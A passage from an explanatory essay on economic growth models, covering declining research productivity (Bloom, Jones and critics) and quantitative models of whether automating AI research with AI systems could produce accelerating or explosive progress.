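Technological growth moves towards this rate whether it starts above or below it. If technology is growing faster, research gets harder more quickly than the number of researchers grows, so growth slows. If it is growing more slowly, the reverse happens. With λ = 1, β = 2 and a research workforce that grows by 4% a year, technology ends up growing by 2% a year.

If the workforce then stops growing, the growth rate falls to 1% after 25 years and to 0.5% after 75. Technology never hits a ceiling, but each doubling takes far longer than the last. A single, permanent doubling of the workforce doubles the growth rate at first, but the rate then falls back, and technology ends up 41% above the level it would otherwise have reached. The ratio λ/β measures these returns to research. Here it is 0.5, so a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about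 0.5%.

So in this model, research effort must keep growing exponentially to sustain steady exponential growth. A country can manage that for a while by moving a larger share of its workers into research, but eventually the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population.

### Measuring research productivity

Jones's evidence came from whole economies, and some economists thought it was misleading. A growing economy makes more kinds of product, so research may be spread across more products while remaining as productive as ever on each one. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by studying individual technologies.

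For most of its cases, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates research productivity by dividing the yearly percentage improvement in a technology by the number of researchers working on it. The available data usually covered spending rather than head counts, so the paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. A company that spends $200 million on research when such workers earn $100,000 counts as having 2,000 researchers, even if part of the money pays for equipment.

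Transistor density on chips rose by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling every two years. Over the same period, the research effort of the main chipmakers and their suppliers grew by 6.8% a year, or 18-fold. Because density was still growing at the same rate, each unit of research effort contributed one-eighteenth as much to that growth in 2014 as in 1971.

Research productivity also fell in farming. Between 1969 and 2009, yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat rose at a fairly steady pace while spending on seed research climbed steeply, so productivity fell by between 3.4% and 9.9% a year. When Bloom and colleagues also counted research on crop protection, such as weedkillers, productivity fell less for the other crops and rose slightly for cotton.

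For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares research spending with the number of new drugs approved in the United States. Research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2015, while the number of drugs per unit of effort fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. For cancer and heart disease, the paper measures output by the years of life saved as death rates dropped, and effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. Productivity fell in every comparison, by factors ranging from 1.2 to 25.

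For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues measured research output as the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has declined somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, and they estimate that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews these results and complementary studies, and finds the same pattern across varied fields.

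### How steep the diminishing returns are

The 18-fold fall is less severe when compared with the enormous improvement in chips. Rearranging the formula for steady growth gives β = λn/g. If λ is 1, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, for chips and about 3.1 for the whole economy.

| | Chip density | Whole US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in research productivity | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| β, if λ = 1 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
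| Feedback exponent p with constant effort | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| Returns to research, λ/β | about 5 | about 0.3 |
| Rise in effort needed to double the technology without slowing down | 15% | 760% |

Research productivity fell at similar rates for chips and for the economy, but during the decline chip density doubled more than 20 times and economic productivity only once or twice.

A β of 0.2 means mildly diminishing returns. If these exponents are right and the chip industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, density would still have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, with growth slowing from 35% a year to about 9%. Density actually rose by a factor of millions, so the extra researchers mattered a great deal, but most people would still call a 1,000-fold rise a technological revolution. If research effort across the whole economy had stayed constant over the same 43 years, productivity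 growth would have fallen from 1.5% a year to 0.5%, and productivity would have risen by only about 40%.

The data in the table give only the ratio of λ to β, not the value of either. If crowding is strong enough that λ is 0.5, β is 0.1 for chips and about 1.6 for the economy. If λ is 0.3, the economy's β is just below 1 and its p is slightly positive. These figures alone therefore don't establish whether past discoveries help or hinder new ones in the economy as a whole.

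The other is that β depends on the unit, as p did for the chess program. A chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as useful. If usefulness rises with the square root of the number of transistors, it grows half as fast for the same research effort, and β doubles to 0.4, which is still far below the estimate for the economy.

### What counts as an idea

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises technology by a fixed percentage. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, shows that the measured trend in research productivity depends heavily on this definition. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, research productivity rose 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because the yearly increase in transistors grew more than a million-fold while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. Equitable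 Growth's short comment *Should-Read* also asks why proportional growth should be the benchmark.

Both calculations are correct, and both fit a p between 0 and 1. The objection is a good one against the paper's title, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might have been more accurate. But what matters for acceleration is whether exponential growth can continue, and percentages are the right measure for that.

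The choice of unit also makes less difference outside the chip industry. Guzey and colleagues note that crop yields have risen in a straight line, as has American total factor productivity since 1950. Absolute gains were roughly constant each year while research effort grew, so productivity per researcher fell whether gains are measured in absolute or percentage terms. The decline is less certain in medicine. Bloom and colleagues switched there from percentage gains to years of life, because life expectancy had risen roughly in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues argue that an extra year is harder to add at 80 than at 60, and that on a scale adjusted for this, medical research became 1.2 times as productive between 1975 and 2006. Life expectancy has no natural unit that would settle the disagreement.

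### Counting researchers by their budgets

Spending is a rough guide to how many people work on a particular problem, because large technology companies research many things. Guzey and colleagues report that only about a tenth of Intel's patents in the 2010s concerned semiconductors. When Bloom and colleagues tried to exclude unrelated research, their estimate of the rise in chip research effort fell from 18-fold to eightfold.

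Guzey and colleagues then add assumptions they call hypothetical. If half of the remaining semiconductor research had nothing to do with packing transistors more densely, the rise is fourfold. If the most gifted engineers had also moved into software, so that the average chip researcher produced a quarter as many ideas, the rise disappears. And if the big chip firms had also become so bureaucratic that everything took twice as long, ideas became easier to find. A post on the blog Nintil suggests that Intel, whose figures produce the steepest declines, may simply have become worse at research.

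These adjustments change the size of the effect. An eightfold rise in effort over 43 years is 4.8% a year, which gives a β of about 0.14, and a fourfold rise gives 0.09. But the effect disappears only if the last two adjustments are about as large as Guzey and colleagues assume, and they offer little direct evidence for either. They themselves find it implausible that the effort needed to double density stayed constant.

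A decline in researchers' average talent would also be a different problem from a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu in which average research productivity falls as more people move into research from other work, because people differ in their research ability. That decline is temporary. In Jones's equation it would be accounted for in L, because simply counting researchers would overstate the growth of effective research effort.

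A more serious objection to the figures for the whole economy is that total factor productivity may be a poor measure of innovation. Between 1973 and 1982, American total factor productivity fell by about 2%, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose 38-fold, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Guzey and colleagues conclude that total factor productivity should never be used to measure innovation. It reflects recessions, regulation and management as well as technology, and it largely misses free products such as Wikipedia, which replaced encyclopedias people paid for.

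Critics are right that measured growth is a poor guide to any one decade or country, but it would have to be very wrong to overturn the long-run result. If technology was improving by 2% a year in the 1930s and research had stayed as productive as it was then, a 23-fold rise in research effort should have produced growth of 46% a year by now. Even generous allowances for unmeasured benefits, such as those of free encyclopedias, do not bring growth close to that rate.

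### Counting inventions

Another approach is to count inventions instead of using economic statistics. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) found that innovation per person peaked in 1873 and had been falling ever since. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), Huebner took about 7,200 important events from a history of science and technology and compared their number with world population. Reason (2005) reports that American patents per person peaked later, in 1915, then halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999.

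Huebner found that a growth model with a ceiling fitted the data better than one of unlimited exponential growth. He estimated that technology had already reached 85% of its economic limit and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

*A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), a MetaFilter post with the same title as Huebner's paper, quotes a review in which John Smart, a futurist who studies accelerating change, replied to Huebner. Smart took the decline seriously but suggested that as people grow richer and technology meets more of their needs, they may lose interest in further invention and turn to personal growth. Innovation started by humans would then level off, as population growth does. In Jones's terms, Smart explains the decline by L, the effort people choose to make, rather than by the supply of worthwhile ideas, which is Huebner's explanation.

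Huebner's evidence does not show which of them is right, and it is weak in other ways. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so innovation per person could fall while the total rose. A list of historic events also depends on its compiler's judgement, and the importance of recent inventions may take decades to become clear. The patent trend has since reversed. The patent counts that Jones used for his recipe model come to about 400 patents per million Americans in 1915 and 570 in 2019, so the rate has passed Huebner's 1915 peak, even if legal changes explain part of the recovery.

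### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

Fort and colleagues have the best patent evidence so far. They matched American patents to 1977–2021 census records of private firms with employees. This let them study the link between research spending and patents separately from the link between patents and growth. Bloom and colleagues had in effect treated the two links as one.

On the first link, research spending by these firms nearly tripled, and patents per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by about half. Earlier studies had found a decline, as did Fort and colleagues when they looked only at publicly listed companies. Those companies account for a shrinking share of patents, as do manufacturers, whose share fell from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s. Patents that later inventors cite and breakthrough patents (the most novel 5%, judged by their wording) also rose per dollar,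 although breakthroughs surged during the computer and internet boom and then dropped back.

Firms also got more patents from increasing their research than they had before. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5% more by the 2010s. Fort and colleagues then used 18 combinations of patent and research measures to test whether firms were patenting less than their research would predict. They found a clear long-term decline in only two, but one of those was the most obvious test, which compares all granted patents with research spending.

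These results count against the more pessimistic versions of the argument, but they are compatible with diminishing returns. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, the number of discoveries per researcher is δA^(1−β), which rises with A whenever β is below 1. If patents are a fair count of discoveries, rising patents per dollar are evidence against a β of 3 but not against a β of 0.2.

The second link also held up. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and the relationship was strongest at the end of the period. The decline after the early 2000s was in the part of this growth that patents did not predict. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now learn less from one another's inventions, perhaps because the largest companies are better at keeping rivals away from theirs. American firms have also moved much of their production abroad, and the data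 exclude sales from that production. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

If this is right, the β of 3.1 for the whole economy is too high, because it includes a loss of growth that occurred outside research. But one of the study's results supports Jones. Patents predicted sales growth of between 1 and 4 percentage points in each five-year period, with no upward trend as research spending nearly tripled. Fort and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why the larger research effort did not bring faster growth, including the unpredictable timing of big inventions.

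The size of β is therefore still disputed, and it clearly differs between technologies. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the industrial evidence as showing a feedback exponent well below 1, which means that stable growth needs ever more research. This conclusion holds for chips even if research effort rose only fourfold, as one estimate suggests.

Nearly all of that extra effort came from outside the loop, as companies hired more people and governments and investors paid for them. The equation describes what happens when L grows for such reasons, but it doesn't require L to come from people. If better technology supplied more research effort, a β as small as the one for chips might not be enough to slow growth. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* lists several forces that could offset a shortage of researchers, including the prospect that artificial intelligence could "augment or even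 replace people as researchers".

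## AI systems that do AI research

If AI systems did the research on AI, each system would help to build a better one, which would then work on its own successor. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic version of this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

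Cunningham and colleagues object that the explosion does not necessarily follow, because design may also become harder. Suppose a machine takes 12 months to design its successor, and each successor designs twice as fast. If each design takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the generations take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. If each design takes three times as much work as the last, the generations take 12, 18, 27 months and so on, so progress slows even though each machine is a better designer than the one before.

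Some of the disagreement about Good's argument comes from vocabulary. In a July 2026 note, METR researchers found that some people call any feedback from AI's capabilities to its improvement "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to cause superexponential growth. Good's prediction requires the stronger kind. Some feedback already exists, since AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

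### How strong the loop has to be

Jones's equation shows how much harder research can get before the loop stops accelerating. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Once AI systems do all the research, research effort L depends on how many of them the available hardware can run. If H is the amount of hardware, then L = HA, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting this into dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β) gives

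dA/dt = δH^λA^(1+λ−β)

The feedback exponent p is now 1 + λ − β, compared with 1 − β for a constant number of human researchers. With hardware fixed, growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, so the returns to research, λ/β, must exceed 1. In that case, 1% more research effort eventually makes AI more than 1% more efficient, which provides more than 1% more research effort.

In the estimates from other industries, λ/β was about 5 for chip density and 0.3 for the whole American economy. If denser chips had supplied research labor in this way, p would have been 1.8 instead of 0.8, and density would have grown hyperbolically. For the economy, p would still have been negative, at −1.1. An explosion can therefore happen despite diminishing returns, but only if they diminish mildly.

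The assumption that L = HA is safest when efficiency means how much compute AI systems need to run, since reducing that directly provides more AI researchers of the same quality. More efficient training instead lets a company build a more capable system with the same hardware. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers then rises in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. This assumption could understate the gain, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

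### One case on each side of the threshold

Chan and colleagues averaged estimates from three fields of AI and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ/β is about 1.4. The table compares this case with one below the threshold and one exactly on it. In all three cases, efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the pace of software progress in training. Nine doublings make AI 512 times as efficient.

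| | λ/β = 1.4 | λ/β = 1 | λ/β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 1.40 and 1.01 | equal | 1 and 1.2 |
| Feedback exponent p | 1.39 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 100% | 115% |
| Time for nine doublings | 17 months | 41 months | 75 months |
| Final growth rate compared with the first | 11 times | the same | 0.29 times |

In the accelerating case, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and the equation reaches infinity two months later. Chan and colleagues stress that the calculation leaves out every limit except diminishing returns, and that λ/β must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

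The λ of 1.40 in this case is oddly high. It implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as many advances, whereas crowding should keep the figure at two or below. Whether progress speeds up depends on the ratio of λ to β, so it still speeds up if both are halved, to 0.7 and 0.505. The amount it speeds up with each doubling is smaller, because that depends on the difference between λ and β. Each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after 32 months.

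Feedback speeds up progress even below the threshold. With λ = 1 and β = 1.2, a human research team of constant size would make AI about 13 times as efficient in 75 months, while AI systems doing the research would make it 512 times as efficient.

Full automation could also raise research effort very suddenly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. If expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's, that hardware could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

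In Jones's equation, a jump of this kind speeds up progress whatever the value of λ/β, but the ratio determines whether the faster growth lasts. If research effort rises 100-fold overnight and λ/β is 0.5, growth slows from then on but stays above its old pace until AI is 100 times as efficient as it was at the jump. If λ/β is 0.83, growth stays above its old pace until AI is ten billion times as efficient, and something outside the equation would surely affect growth before then. A ratio slightly below the threshold of 1 is therefore little reassurance that growth would soon return to its old pace.

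### When AI does only part of the research

People still do part of the work, so a 1% rise in efficiency adds less than 1% to research effort. The rule of multiplying elasticities along each loop and adding the loops together covers this case. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, existing algorithms help researchers directly, with a strength of 1 − β. The other loop runs from efficiency to AI capabilities, from capabilities to research effort, and from research effort back to efficiency. If a 1% rise in efficiency adds e% to research effort, the total is

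p = (1 − β) + λe

With full automation, e is 1, which gives the earlier result. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 0.7. Full automation then gives a total of 1.3, and progress accelerates. If e is 0.5, the total is 0.8, and progress slows. Progress accelerates only if e exceeds β/λ, which is 0.7 here.

If returns to research are high, progress can therefore accelerate while people still do some of the work, but it slows even under full automation if λ/β is below 1. In its note, METR identifies how strongly algorithmic progress responds to better AI capabilities as the most uncertain link. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop has been below the threshold so far.

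Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that measuring research effort with a single number hides the difference between efficiency and capability. If effort were just hardware times efficiency, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Efficiency is how much work a given chip does on the tasks AI can do, and capability is the share of all tasks that AI can do.

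In this model, self-sustaining acceleration requires both AI capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same hardware has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AI systems doing research does not grow. The slower of the two improvements sets the long-run pace. AI never does all the research, but progress can still explode if the share done by humans shrinks quickly enough.

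### Estimates of the returns to software research

In Jones's formula for steady growth, λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied the idea-production model to computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and got a value below 1. Most later estimates are higher. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast several kinds of software had improved with how fast research on them had grown in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made another estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), as did Ho and Parker Whitfill in *The Software Intelligence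 Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Tadepalli collected these figures and added a new one.

| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
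| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges include values above and below 1. Tadepalli's figure comes from annual growth of about 2.5-fold in efficiency and 2.4-fold in staff at leading AI companies. At 1.07, growth would accelerate only slightly, since each doubling of all the research done so far would raise the growth rate by about 5%.

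The numerator is the less certain part of the calculation because efficiency growth could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. This range accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli drew random values for each input 200,000 times. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

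For capability, Tadepalli used METR's task-length measure, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of its growth to software and the rest to hardware. Judging by how long people take to do 96 of METR's tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that remains for humans. These figures give a central estimate of 3.45 for the returns for capability, well above the threshold, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them.

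Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The capability estimate is especially fragile because it assumes that a system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But some short research tasks are hard for AI for reasons unrelated to their length.

All the estimates come from years when hardware was growing quickly, and Chan and colleagues think this may have inflated them. Some algorithms help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power than when they train with little. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore come from hardware growth, and that part would disappear if hardware stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, and including them would raise the estimates.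 Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field. If researchers in neighbouring fields contributed and their numbers grew at a different rate, the results could be too high or too low.

Davidson and Houlden guessed that there was about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same period. These probabilities are judgements based on a wide range for λ/β, so they are no more reliable than that range.

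### Several loops at once

Hardware could also help sustain the acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip design, or produces more chips. It gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production, though these numbers are also judgements. The high figure for production makes sense because a second chip factory can copy the first without new ideas. Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, first issued in 2023, similarly concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth, while automating research alone might not.

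Linked loops need a different calculation from the one for software alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. For each pair of sectors, an elasticity measures how much one sector's technology affects the other's rate of improvement. These elasticities form a matrix, and growth accelerates if its largest eigenvalue exceeds 1.

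Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two sectors, software (S) and chips (C):

dS/dt = 0.1 S^0.7 C^0.4

dC/dt = 0.1 C^0.7 S^0.4

The matrix is

| Effect of a 1% higher level of | Software | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| on the pace of software improvement | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| on the pace of chip improvement | 0.4% | 0.7% |

If both technologies improve by 1%, both rates of improvement rise by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%. The factor of 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue, which corresponds to p for a single technology. In general, when the technologies advance together in the right proportions, the percentage rise in each sector's rate of improvement equals the largest eigenvalue times the percentage improvement in its technology.

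Growth can accelerate only if software and chips both improve. If both start at 1 and initially grow by 10% a year, but chips then stop improving, software reaches 21 after 50 years and its growth rate falls to 4%. The result is the same for chips if software stops improving. If both keep improving, each reaches 1,024 in that time and is growing by 20% a year, on a hyperbola that becomes infinite in year 100.

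Adding up the loops gives the wrong answer here. The direct software loop is 0.7 and the loop through chips is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, for a total of 0.86, which is below 1 and would imply that growth slows. This total is too low because chip technology also builds on itself, so a lasting improvement in software eventually raises the level of chip technology by more than its immediate effect. The simple sum works only when a single technology accumulates. When two sectors each fall short of 1 alone, growth accelerates if the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the two shortfalls. Here the cross-effects multiply to 0.16 and the shortfalls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so growth accelerates. If each cross-effect were 0.2, their product would be 0.04 and growth would slow. Growth would also slow if software helped chips but chips did nothing for software, because the product would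 be zero however large the help.

A sector close to the threshold needs only small effects from other sectors to cross it. If software's own loop had a strength of 0.95, the shortfalls would multiply to 0.015, so cross-effects of 0.3 and 0.06, which multiply to 0.018, would be enough. This may explain why modest automation in other sectors has such a large effect in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which they calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% of research tasks automated in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. That date depends on the same uncertain software returns as the other forecasts.

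The economy adds further loops. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more hardware and data. Companies use some of the hardware for research on algorithms and the rest to train larger models, which can raise capabilities even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues note that the same equations apply to one company's revenue or the whole economy's output. The loops through hardware are slower than the software loop, because a company can use a better model in its research almost immediately but may wait years for new factories and data centres.

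### Improvements shared between organisations

The sectors in such a matrix can also be organisations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes each organisation by a reproduction number, a term epidemiologists use for the average number of people that one infected person infects. Here it compares how much a small improvement in AI boosts later research with how much it increases the difficulty of further progress. The boost excludes whatever fails testing or never reaches the next system. If the boost is larger than the increase in difficulty, the number is above 1 and improvements amplify one another. When both effects are constant and capability is the logarithm of A, the reproduction number is exactly λ/β.

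Fast progress does not by itself mean the reproduction number is above 1. In Burtsev's model, more money or staff speeds up research without changing this number, just as raising k speeds up growth without changing p. The number can also rise above 1 and later fall back as one approach to AI runs out of opportunities. In one simulation it was above 1 only briefly, but AI still reached a chosen milestone in 13 years instead of 24.

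The matrix from the previous example can also describe two laboratories, each with a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own and a gain of 0.4 from the other's improvements. Each alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they reach 1.1. Burtsev suggests that improvements spread when laboratories watch competitors, reuse software and hire from the same pool of researchers. He compared three simulated laboratories that shared a great deal with three that shared little. The open group put in 20% less effort, and none of its laboratories had a reproduction number above 1 on its own. It still went from the first capability milestone to the second in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed group.

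Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured how much one AI laboratory's improvements speed up research at another. Several of the estimates of λ/β are based on a whole field's progress and researchers, so they already include the benefits of sharing. A single company that kept its discoveries secret and learned little from its rivals might have lower returns than those in the table.

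### Acceleration in AI research but not in the economy

The software loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, but that AI need not be good at nursing, construction or running a company. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities appear in their condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate.

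Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if they keep gaining enough from better algorithms. Suppose p is 1.2, so the growth rate of efficiency rises by 15% each time efficiency doubles. Suppose also that with each doubling, the percentage by which a 1% rise in efficiency improves broad capabilities shrinks by a fifth. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls by about 8% per doubling, so AI's usefulness to the rest of the economy grows more and more slowly even as algorithms improve at an increasing rate.

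AI may speed up some fields more than others because it learns most easily where a computer can check the answer. For example, an AI system can test a change to a training program, measure the result and try again. Chan and colleagues expect advances in fields such as biology to depend more on experiments that are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with rapid advances in software, mathematics and games but slow progress in messier fields.

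The same unevenness could stop the acceleration within AI research itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each need 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency does not quite double. Some improvements also have a low limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect these limits to produce growth spurts, in which efficiency gains accelerate for a while and then slow until AI can improve the part it couldn't before.

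A narrow acceleration could still become a broad one. For example, an AI system optimizing only for its score on a research benchmark might find a way to train models on far fewer examples. Models could then learn many tasks that have too little training data today.

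## Inputs that cannot keep up

AI research needs computing power, data and human decisions as well as the work that AI systems can take over. If a feedback loop improves only some of these inputs, the others eventually limit progress, and growth slows even while the improved inputs keep getting better.

Suppose a research project takes ten hours. AI can speed up nine of them, but in the tenth a person has to decide what to try next. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 hours and goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does its part 100 times as fast, the project takes 1.09 hours and goes 9.2 times as fast. However fast the AI gets, the person still needs an hour, so the project can never go more than ten times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it can run in parallel.

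The earlier formula p = (1 − β) + λe shows how this weakens the loop. The term e is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in AI efficiency. It starts at 0.9, because AI's part takes 90% of the time, and falls as that share shrinks. The table assumes λ = 1 and β = 0.7.

| AI efficiency | Speed of research | Feedback exponent p | Growth rate compared with the start | Growth rate if AI could speed up all ten hours |
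|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 7.9 |

Growth accelerates until AI is about four times as efficient and then slows. Anyone who measured p at the start would have found the loop above the threshold.

### Substitutes and complements

No amount of AI work can replace the human hour in this example, but in practice more of one input can often make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use σ% more of it relative to the other. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Left and right shoes are perfect complements, with a σ of zero.

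The standard formula for combining two inputs, X and Z, is

F = [aX^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where a is the weight on X. Let both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and let X rise 10,000-fold while Z stays the same. Output rises about 2,550-fold if σ is 2 and 100-fold if σ is 1 (where the formula becomes X^a Z^(1−a)). If σ is 0.5, output only doubles, and even an infinite amount of X would add almost nothing more.

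### Automation and weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat production and research as sets of tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. The tasks that improve slowly then limit output, however fast the others improve. The idea comes from the economist William Baumol, who observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, and most spending goes to work that is still expensive. The fastest computer of 2016 was more than 100 billion times as fast as the wartime Colossus, yet economic growth had not sped up. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

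If machines take over a fixed share of research tasks, technology improves faster for a while, but the long-run growth rate does not change as long as research has diminishing returns. Automating a fixed percentage of the remaining tasks every year does raise the long-run growth rate. With σ = 0.5, a constant number of researchers and 5% of the remaining tasks automated each year, effective research effort grows by about 10% a year. Half of this growth comes from researchers concentrating on fewer tasks, and half from removing weak links. With λ = 1 and β = 2, technology then grows exponentially, at 5% a year. For growth to accelerate, the percentage of remaining tasks automated each year must itself rise, as it can in Tadepalli's model.

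Full automation of research removes the human bottleneck, because society can build machines much faster than it can train researchers. Better ideas then raise output, which pays for more machines, which produce more ideas. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, this loop leads to a finite-time singularity if β is below 1. If σ is exactly 1 and β is 0.5, automating half the tasks in both production and research is enough to cause the singularity.

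Even full automation does not help if an essential process barely improves. Carnot's theorem, for example, limits how much of its heat a power plant can turn into work, and no amount of intelligence can change that limit. Replacing researchers with AI may not help either if the supply of machines stays fixed.

### How large the gains from automation could be

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of current costs, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table applies this formula to different values of s.

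| Share of costs made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the software industry) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (about half of all pay) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Using a σ of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American private business have improved at a given task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers since 1950. They simulate an economy in which automation and research speed each other up. If machines continue to improve at that pace, economic growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need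 people.

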